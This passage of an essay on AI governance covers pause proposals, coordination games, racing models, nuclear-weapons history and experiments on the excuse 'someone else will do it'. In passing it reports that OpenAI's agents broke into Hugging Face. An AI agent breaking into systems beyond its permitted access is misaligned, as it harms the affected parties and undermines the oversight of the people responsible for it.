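The terms of a proposal matter too. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one lesson researchers have drawn for AI is that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's September plan combined talks with China and continued limits on its access to chips. Beijing called it a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Chip controls may give the democracies more time, as Amodei hopes, but they also give China a reason to refuse the agreement that would put that time to use.

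Lifland favours an early American pause, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would let the United States test China's intentions instead of assuming them, but it would use up some of the American lead.

### Stopping, delaying and shaping

People who call restraint futile often mean that nobody can stop AI for good. Even if they are right, it could still be possible to delay AI by several years or to set rules that shape how companies build it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to stop building AI, but it could change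 which safeguards a model has even if it doesn't change when the model is released.

A delay can also preserve the option to stop later. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Moving slowly leaves impatient people worse off, but if the society discovers in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous, it can still stop before taking a step it can't reverse. The paper argues that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because stronger models had since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. It was published in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

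*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt and treats a shorter pause as second best. It says a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

Barnett argues that governments need largely the same equipment and inspectors whether they want to halt AI, slow it or steer it with high confidence. That makes it hard to claim that the world could verify a slowdown but never a pause. This is only partly a problem for Amodei, because most of his plan concerns companies in democratic countries, whose own regulators could enforce a speed limit without China's permission. But he also has a plan for global coordination, and if inspectors could confirm that a Chinese laboratory had slowed down, they could probably confirm that it had stopped. The remaining objections to a pause would then be about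 whether governments want one.

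## Can the prediction make itself true?

Whether a government or company wants a pause depends partly on what it expects other governments or companies to do. If two builders would both rather hold back but each expects the other to go ahead, both may build, making both predictions true. Whether this can happen depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

### Two games that differ in one number

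Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to build a risky technology without knowing what the other will choose. The tables below show how much each company values each outcome, from 0 to 10, with A's value first. Both companies would be fairly happy if neither built it (8) and unhappy if both did (4). The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other builds it (0).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that builds alone gets 10, perhaps because it takes the whole market.

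| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A builds | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

A does better by building if B holds back (10 instead of 8) and also if B builds (4 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both build and get 4, although each would have got 8 if both had held back. A may correctly predict that B will build, but the prediction isn't why A builds, since A would build even if it were certain that B wouldn't.

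The assurance game changes only the value of building alone, from 10 to 6. That value could be lower because the technology is dangerous even to the only company that has it.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| A builds | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

Here A does better to hold back if B holds back, and to build if B builds. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 8p to A on average, and building is worth 6p + 4(1 − p). Holding back is the better choice when

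8p > 6p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

So A will build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. This is the only game in which the prediction "they will build it" is a cause of building. A speech or a false rumour that lowers A's confidence that B won't build from 70% to 60% is enough to make A build, even though what both companies want hasn't changed.

The more rivals A has, the more it must trust each one. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the outcome by building, A has to think each is about 90% likely to hold back. A needs less trust if being left behind is less of a disaster. With B as the only rival, the threshold would fall to 50% if being left behind were worth 2 instead of 0. If it were worth 5, A should hold back whatever B did.

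Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the first game to AI, on the grounds that everyone may be safer slowing down together but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. Which one applies depends on whether a lab would carry on if it were sure all the others had stopped.

Asking the labs doesn't settle it. In both games A gains if B holds back, even if A plans to build, so A has a reason to promise restraint whatever its real intentions. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990. AI leaders' public support for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

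### How a race affects safety

Expectations about rivals can also change how carefully people build. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams that have all decided to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

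A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another variable, µ, is how much skill matters in the race. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the levels of safety at which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so each team wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the cut also costs the team ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now has a riskier AI. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en),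 so the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. They also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
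| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from a gamble. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by skipping precautions. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead.

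Adding teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to win without taking big risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, and teams in the model can't choose to stop. But the model describes a second way in which a prediction about rivals can do harm. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by repeatedly lowering their safety a little in response to one another. Trusting rivals to be careful doesn't solve this problem as it does in the assurance game, because a team could still gain by being slightly less careful than its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building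 trust so that the teams care less about who wins.

### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began because American and British scientists expected Germany to build an atomic bomb. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It was Joseph Rotblat's only reason for taking part. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. He would have preferred that nobody had the bomb, so he was a player in an assurance game.

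German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and their physicists continued a small research programme. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little those physicists had achieved. Rotblat was by then at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico. When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans had given up, Rotblat asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve.

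Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because it might save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because leaving might damage their careers. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

The prediction that someone would build the bomb came true when the people who had feared this built it themselves. Learning that they had been wrong about Germany did not stop them. By late 1944 the project had more than 100,000 workers, enormous factories and new purposes unrelated to a German bomb. American leaders would by then have gone ahead even if they had been certain that nobody else would, so Rotblat's game no longer described their choice. Correcting a mistaken expectation probably does the most good before large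 investments begin.

The Soviet Union was reacting to others as well. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission. Physicists were withholding it to keep information from Germany. Flerov concluded that they must be working on a secret bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies provided much better evidence, and after Hiroshima Stalin ordered an all-out effort.

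### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials had expected. Edward Teller and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue one. All eight members who attended the October meeting opposed a crash programme.

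They gave different reasons. Six members thought the United States should never build the weapon, and hoped that its refusal would set an example. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one anyway, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. In assurance game terms, they thought being left behind was bad but bearable, so the United States could refrain from building the weapon whatever it expected Stalin to do.

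Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. This was plausible, since American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust.

President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. According to people involved, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said they could, he answered that the United States had no choice. He was assuming that the Soviets would build whatever they could and that the United States would then have to match them. His government never raised the idea of a pledge with the Soviets. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion fuel in 1953, and one comparable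 to the American design in 1955.

Andrei Sakharov, who started work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and later became the country's best-known dissident, thought American restraint would have changed nothing. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his police chief Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and would have seen any American pause as a trick or a weakness to exploit. His view is credible because Soviet physicists were working on the bomb well before Truman's decision, and because he had no wish to excuse Stalin.

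But Sakharov was a physicist in his twenties and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view of what Stalin would have done is an informed guess. Less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government issued a new order to build the bomb. The timing suggests the American decision affected how hard the Soviets worked, even if they would have gone ahead without it.

If Sakharov was right, "they will build it" was true of the Soviets regardless of American fear. Even so, Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited for a Soviet test, because its largest atomic bombs would have been an adequate deterrent while it caught up. But Truman did not know, as York later did, how slowly the Soviet programme had gone.

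### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. People who believe they are in a race are more likely to see other countries as threats, and find it harder to talk to them or to spend time on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated this danger as separate from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning one. They wanted politicians and researchers to describe AI as a shared project rather than a race.

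In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. Both papers make a reasonable case from history and public statements, but neither measures how much such language affects what governments spend or build. Chinese officials also respond to American chip controls, which probably matter more to them than speeches do.

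Leach looked for the effect of such beliefs on lawmakers in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. She sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. At the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" because AI was spreading all over the world.

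Leach argues that the belief in inevitability weakened the case for limits by making the senators' job easier. Senators can't be blamed for failing to stop AI if nobody can stop it. Senator Blumenthal dismissed a pause at a hearing where two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one. A senator who won't propose a pause because it lacks support also helps keep it from gaining support.

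She also noticed that witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. They could have answered that AI is unstoppable and only the American lead is fragile. NVIDIA's William Dally did tell the senators to be careful about "preserving the U.S. lead". But that argument is about who will build AI, and it gives no reason to think that an agreement covering all the builders would fail.

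The study can't show that the senators would have supported stricter laws if they had believed something else. Leach chose and interpreted the passages herself, and a senator may call something inevitable to justify a position taken for other reasons. Blumenthal also supported some limits, even though he didn't believe in a pause. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models, but Congress never passed the proposal.

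### Ways to change what rivals expect

A conditional pledge, like the one Fermi and Rabi had in mind, removes much of the need for trust. Suppose A and B can each sign a promise to hold back that takes effect only when both have signed. If A signs in the assurance game, it gets 8 if B signs too, and remains free to build if B doesn't. Signing leaves A holding back alone only if B breaks its word. Some American states have made a similar pledge to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

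In a prisoner's dilemma a pledge isn't enough, because each company would gain 2 by breaking it (10 instead of 8). Suppose the penalty for cheating is 5 and inspectors catch a cheat with probability d. A company then gains from cheating only if 5d is less than 2, so inspectors need to catch at least 40% of cheats. Verification helps in the assurance game too, because it gives each side a reason to believe the other is keeping its promise.

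Confirming that a lab has kept to a limit should calm its rivals, but if the race model is right, telling a close second how near it is to the leader could make both less careful. Armstrong and colleagues admit that keeping such information secret can itself hinder trust. Inspectors could try to report whether a lab is complying while revealing as little as possible about how capable its AI systems are.

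None of this helps if one side doesn't want the agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. If China valued such a deal at only 5, it would do better by building (6), even if it fully trusted the United States to hold back. The two countries would then have to negotiate over the terms.

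### The letter from AI company employees

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, came out on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories, who included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

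John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because company A may be sure that company B would like to hold back, but still build because it fears that B doubts A. Each company could learn what its own staff think from a private survey, but a public list of names also lets it see what its rivals' staff think and know that its rivals can see the same about its own.

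Signing a letter is easy, though, and most of these employees can't decide what their companies build. The letter is better evidence that many people at rival companies share a worry than that the companies would keep an agreement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, so the letter was not simply a staff revolt against management.

In September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September the heads of several companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Under the accord,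 the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. Unless the company publishes those reports, its rivals will learn little about whether it is keeping its promises.

On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the planned dialogue between the United States and China had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Their channel for reporting incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

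In Washington, the companies' warnings have also annoyed people whose support they need. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Anthropic proposed a safety bill in October, but one of its senior policy staff withdrew parts of it after a backlash. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement".

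It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only a week earlier, and that alarmed many of the same employees, executives and officials. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The companies could coordinate through a conditional pledge without waiting for Congress, but competitors who agree to limit what they develop may need assurances that they aren't breaking antitrust law.

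## Do people behave worse when they believe they are replaceable?

Expecting others to do something anyway can change what a person is willing to do, and what companies and governments decide. Economists have tested the effect on individuals by paying people to do something most of them think is wrong, and varying whether someone else could do it instead. The evidence about people who build AI comes mostly from interviews.

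### Mice, money and repeated choices

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published *Morals and Markets*, an experiment in which people in Bonn could take €10 and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, which saved some of them. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once.

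Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that traders in large markets excuse themselves by thinking, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." That excuse can't explain what happened when people traded in pairs, because either trader could save the mouse by refusing to trade.

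The comparison was also flawed because the people who decided alone chose once, while the traders had ten rounds in which to give in. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of bargaining and repetition. Their participants, students in Zurich, could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, a charity would lose a 60-franc donation for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62 students, all but one expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. About 400 others made the choice once or ten times, with or without bargaining. The table gives the share who would accept 10 francs or less for themselves.

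| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference, but repetition did. Part of the rise comes from the counting method, since one lapse in ten rounds put someone in the right-hand column. Using each person's median choice instead lowers the ten-round figures to about 57% for both groups, still well above 41%. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may feel one good choice permits a worse one later, though they didn't design the experiment to test this.

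### Groups in which nobody is decisive

Unlike the two studies above, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) isolated replaceability. In its experiment, 128 people made a choice in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone decided privately and at the same time whether to take €10. Anyone who took the money kept it, but if even one member took it, all eight of the group's mice died. A refusal therefore saved the mice only if the other seven people also refused.

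In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of people deciding alone about one mouse. At least one person took it in every group, so all the mice died. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the 124 people who decided alone appear to be the same ones as in the 2013 study, so the two mouse results aren't fully independent. But each group had eight lives at stake instead of one, which probably made people more reluctant and hid some of the effect.

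Falk and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let the pleasure of receiving €10 be worth 1, and let c be how much the death of the mice would trouble a person, in the same units. If p is the person's estimate of the chance that all the others will refuse, someone who cares only about consequences takes the money when

p × c ≤ 1

A person with a c of 3 would refuse if the decision were theirs alone (p = 1), but would take the money if they thought there was a 25% chance that everyone else would refuse, because 0.25 × 3 is less than 1. As this predicts, people took the money more often when they thought they were less decisive. But about 18% of those who saw no chance of saving the mice still refused.

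Falk and colleagues asked about these beliefs just after the choice, so some people may have given an answer that made them look better. To check, they ran a second experiment in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and asked 87 outsiders to predict the results. The outsiders, who had no choice of their own to justify, estimated about the same chance of being decisive as the participants did.

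Both groups greatly overestimated the chance that all seven others would donate, which was about 0.2% given that 41.7% of people chose to donate. Participants thought their choices mattered far more than they did, and they behaved worse as they learned otherwise. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, and that share barely changed in a second round. Among people deciding in groups, 58.3% kept it, and the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the second round, after they had learned that their group's donation was lost.

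In another version, the eight members chose in turn and could see what had happened so far. About 32% of people kept the money when everybody before them had chosen to donate, compared with about 95% once someone had destroyed the donation. The people who went first kept it about as often as people deciding alone, perhaps because they hoped to set an example. In the second round, after most of those hopes had failed, 76.7% of those who went first kept it.

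Taking €10 after the donation is already lost costs the charity nothing more. Whether people who did this behaved worse, or just sensibly, depends on whether replaceability is a valid excuse. The group-level result is clearer, since only two of the 30 groups kept their donation in the first round.

### Does a clear norm stop people from using the excuse?

In their working paper *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" by comparing situations in which another participant could take a selfish action with ones in which nobody else could. People did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the action. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

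The version Bartling and Özdemir published in a journal six years later, under the same title, is much more cautious. In the abstract, they say only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect, and they no longer mention more selfish choices where there is no norm. The caution is sensible. Finding no increase in selfishness under a norm doesn't prove there was none, since a study can miss a small effect. Situations that differ in their norms may also differ in other ways that matter.

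A larger study, *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), found that people used the excuse despite a norm. Its series of experiments involved 1,022 people, mostly students in Amsterdam and Tilburg. Groups of five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good, and each unit traded cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades were profitable enough to outweigh that loss, but the last ones gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share.

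The three main markets differed in how much each person could trade. With a limit of one or three units, anyone who abstained reduced the number of possible trades. With no limit, a single buyer and a single seller could make all the trades, so abstaining achieved nothing unless the others abstained too.

| Limit per trader | Share of possible trades that took place | People who tried to make the €0.20 trades |
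|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

In the market without a limit, people traded as if the vaccines were worth nothing. Yet when the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a first donation to get €0.20 for themselves. Participants in all three markets rated the trading as inappropriate, to about the same degree, so people still accepted the norm but had stopped following it. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness in the market had "almost made me cry".

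Two findings count against the idea that a few greedy people made most of these trades. Of the people who had cared more than average about the donations at the start, 72% still tried to make the worst trades. And when Ziegler and colleagues filled markets with people who cared moderately about the donations and knew that the others did too, 99.8% of the trades took place.

The best evidence that beliefs cause the behaviour comes from a 2023 experiment with 200 people, all of whom traded without a limit. Before the low-profit trades, half saw results from earlier groups in which many people had tried to make such trades, and the other half saw results from groups in which nobody had. Those shown many attempts expected about seven of the nine other traders to take part, while those shown none expected fewer than four. Among people who had the first chance to make an offer, 70% of those shown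 many attempts made one, compared with 44% of those shown none. The gap narrowed in later rounds, as people saw what their own group was doing.

This is about as direct a test of the replacement excuse as a laboratory can provide, but it has weaknesses. Ziegler and colleagues measured beliefs in two ways, by paying people for accurate guesses about how many others would trade and by asking how likely it was that their own choice would matter. The two measures were unrelated among traders, and only the guesses predicted who traded most. Also, people who see that nobody in an earlier group traded may infer that trading is shameful, as well as that others are unlikely to replace them.

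It is unclear why the norm seems to have held in one set of experiments and collapsed in the other. The traders in Amsterdam could see each other making deals, which may have weakened the norm in a way that private choices would not. If so, a rule that everyone professes does little to stop people from using the excuse when they can see each other breaking it.

Ziegler and colleagues conclude from this that removing the worst participants from a market may achieve little if others can take their place, but that capping how much each participant can trade makes each refusal to trade matter again. An overall quota that traders compete for could have the opposite effect, because anyone who gives up a share leaves it for someone else.

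### A sentence can be enough

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, but *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed 2,369 people representative of the German population. They chose between a cheaper product and a more expensive one that caused less carbon dioxide, such as a flight or a train journey from Munich to Paris. Some read that the flight would take place anyway and that if they didn't take it, someone else might. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points, from roughly a third. The effect was similar but statistically weaker for T-shirts, and not significant for apples.

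The flights were hypothetical. The researchers picked a fifth of the participants at random and carried out one of their choices, either paying them the money they had saved or donating to a charity that reduces emissions. No other participant could cancel that donation, so the excuse didn't apply to the only real consequence of the choice. One sentence about other people still changed what some participants did, and it made them expect more selfishness from others.

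Telling people that a seat might stay empty if they didn't fly raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 percentage points, more than the replacement excuse did. This excuse makes the opposite assumption, that nobody will replace them. A company that has already paid to train a model could use similar reasoning to justify releasing it. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that people may use whichever excuse is available, and that taking away the replacement excuse wouldn't always change what they do.

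Miguel Abellan's conference abstract, *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, describes an experiment to test how much the number of potential replacements matters. A seller offers a product that harms a third person if anyone buys it. There are one, two or four possible buyers, and each gets a chance only if those before have refused. Abellan planned to run the experiment online over 24 rounds in February 2024, so the abstract has no results. In a market of four, a buyer who knows that the other three have refused can't say that someone else will buy the product. The same would be true of the last engineer able to finish a project.

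### What AI developers tell interviewers

David Gray Widder, Dawn Nafus, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb interviewed contributors to an open-source tool for making deepfakes, realistic fake videos that often put one person's face on another's body. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022) reports that contributors relied on several ideas to explain their responsibilities, including that the technology was inevitable and that it was neutral, so responsibility for harm lay with whoever misused it. They also relied on "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose.

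Only the first of these is a version of the argument from demand. A contributor who learned that nobody else would have built the tool could still say that it was neutral, or that users should be free to do as they like with it. Open-source developers are also unusual in that those who leave may really be easy to replace, partly because they have already published code that anyone can copy and develop without them.

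Interviews like these are good evidence of which justifications developers find acceptable enough to give a researcher, and they can reveal reasons an economist would not have thought to test. But they are poor evidence of why someone joined a project. A programmer may have joined because the problem was interesting, first thought about inevitability when an interviewer asked about harm, and then sincerely but mistakenly given it as the reason for joining. Interviews with current contributors also miss people who stayed away or left because they thought their work would make a difference.

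Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of the energy company Enron, who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but that this didn't excuse what he did. Like the traders in Amsterdam, he apparently thought he was replaceable and still thought the act was wrong. But he said this after his conviction, when it was in his interest to sound remorseful, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time.

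Later studies suggest that many AI practitioners give other reasons for not taking responsibility. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought that preventing harm was outside their job or their power. Because they built modules that other people would combine into products, they tended to leave ethical questions to those before or after them in the supply chain. This reasoning doesn't depend on being replaceable, since an engineer may be the only person able to write a module and still think that other people are responsible for how it is used.

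*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 conditions that can leave nobody accountable for what an AI system does, including responsibility spread over many people. The list draws on earlier research and interviews with another 27 AI professionals, 13 of them in technical jobs. Two of the conditions came up only in the interviews: some practitioners said that certain actors can't be punished, and some didn't know of the standards they were supposed to meet. The study examined when accountability fails, not why engineers take part in harmful work, so it can't show how common the replacement excuse is.

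Replaceability can also act as a threat to engineers. *It's about power* (2023), by Widder and three colleagues, examines software engineers' ethical concerns through 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The engineers' concerns included military work and surveillance, but insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do. An engineer whose visa depends on the job, and whom the company could quickly replace, has a strong reason to keep quiet. Observers couldn't tell whether this engineer was afraid or had accepted the excuse that someone else would build it anyway.

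### From the laboratory to the engineering team

The experiments support the claim that expecting others to do harm anyway makes some people more willing to do it themselves. Engineers are probably affected too, but it is much harder to say how strongly. Their work differs from the laboratory in several ways, some of which may strengthen the effect and others weaken it.

- **Certainty.** In the market without limits, another trader could step in within seconds and cause exactly the same harm. Ziegler and colleagues designed it so that traders remained fully replaceable whatever they had done before. An engineer has to guess whether a replacement would take weeks or months, and do the job as well. That should weaken the excuse for anyone who thinks it through, but it also leaves more room for a convenient guess.
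- **Stakes.** An engineer may risk a salary and a career instead of €10, which makes refusing much more expensive. The possible harm is also greater than the loss of a few doses of vaccine, which should make some people more reluctant.
- **Colleagues.** Most participants chose anonymously, while engineers know one another and can act together. Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven, which none of the groups of eight could have done. But colleagues can also make questionable work seem normal.
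- **Choice of job.** Experimenters assign people to treatments at random. Engineers choose their employers, and those with the strongest objections to a project may never apply. A team could therefore be less troubled by its work than the average participant, even if nobody on it had ever used the excuse.

Experience is probably the most worrying of the differences. An engineer usually makes many small decisions over several years, and in the experiments, people who made repeated choices gave in more often. People in the groups of eight became more selfish as they learned how little their own refusals achieved. An engineer who sees a colleague resign in protest and the company fill the job within a month learns something similar. The resignation may have had other effects, such as delaying the product or encouraging others to object, but these are harder to see from inside the team.

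Companies could apply the lesson about individual limits within their own teams by requiring a particular safety engineer to approve a release, so that the engineer can't assume somebody else will approve it anyway. This would help only if managers couldn't give the decision to a more willing colleague when the engineer refused.

A better test would study engineers before they decide whether to join a project. Researchers could tell some of them how long earlier replacements actually took, such as the seven months the Pentagon needed to remove Claude, and compare how many in each group accepted the work. If belief in replacement matters as much to engineers as it did to the traders in Amsterdam, those who learned of a long delay should refuse more often. If they don't, then pay, interest in the work or fear of losing a job would more likely explain why engineers take part.

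## Are you less to blame if someone else would have done it?

In the cases so far, replacements often came late or with different safeguards. To judge the excuse itself, we can assume it is completely true. This time, the engineer with the order for phone-tracking software writes it, and the police use it to find journalists. If the engineer had refused, a colleague with the same skills would have started that same morning and finished an identical program on the same day the engineer did.

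The engineer's case raises three separate questions: whether the act was wrong, whether the engineer is to blame, and what the engineer owes the journalists afterwards. The answers can differ. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle has harmed the patient. Nobody would blame her, but most people would still expect her to talk to the family.

### A weapons scientist and a hundred bandits

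Much of the modern discussion starts with *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover 1975). Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover noticed that people could use the same excuse to defend almost any wrong, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer. Yet he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find the argument very hard to refute.

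In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they return with moral doubts. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and no villager would notice the loss of one, so this time every bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. They leave believing that none of them has harmed anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, an act with an unnoticeable effect counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, which he called the principle of divisibility. Each bandit took 100 beans, so each did as much harm as in the first raid.

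The bandit example rebuts the excuse that my share of the harm is too small to matter, but not the replacement excuse. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept another 100 beans. Now suppose that a spare bandit waits outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, just as someone else would replace the engineer. Staying at home then saves no beans, so there is no harm to divide.

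Glover also rejected the reply "What if everyone did that?" He argued that an honest description of the scientist's act has to mention that an equally qualified substitute would otherwise take the job. If every scientist in that position took the job, there would be no more weapons than if they all left it to their substitutes. Leaving the substitute out means ignoring what other people will really do, which can lead to disaster. For example, a country that disarms because it would be good if every country did may be the only one to disarm.

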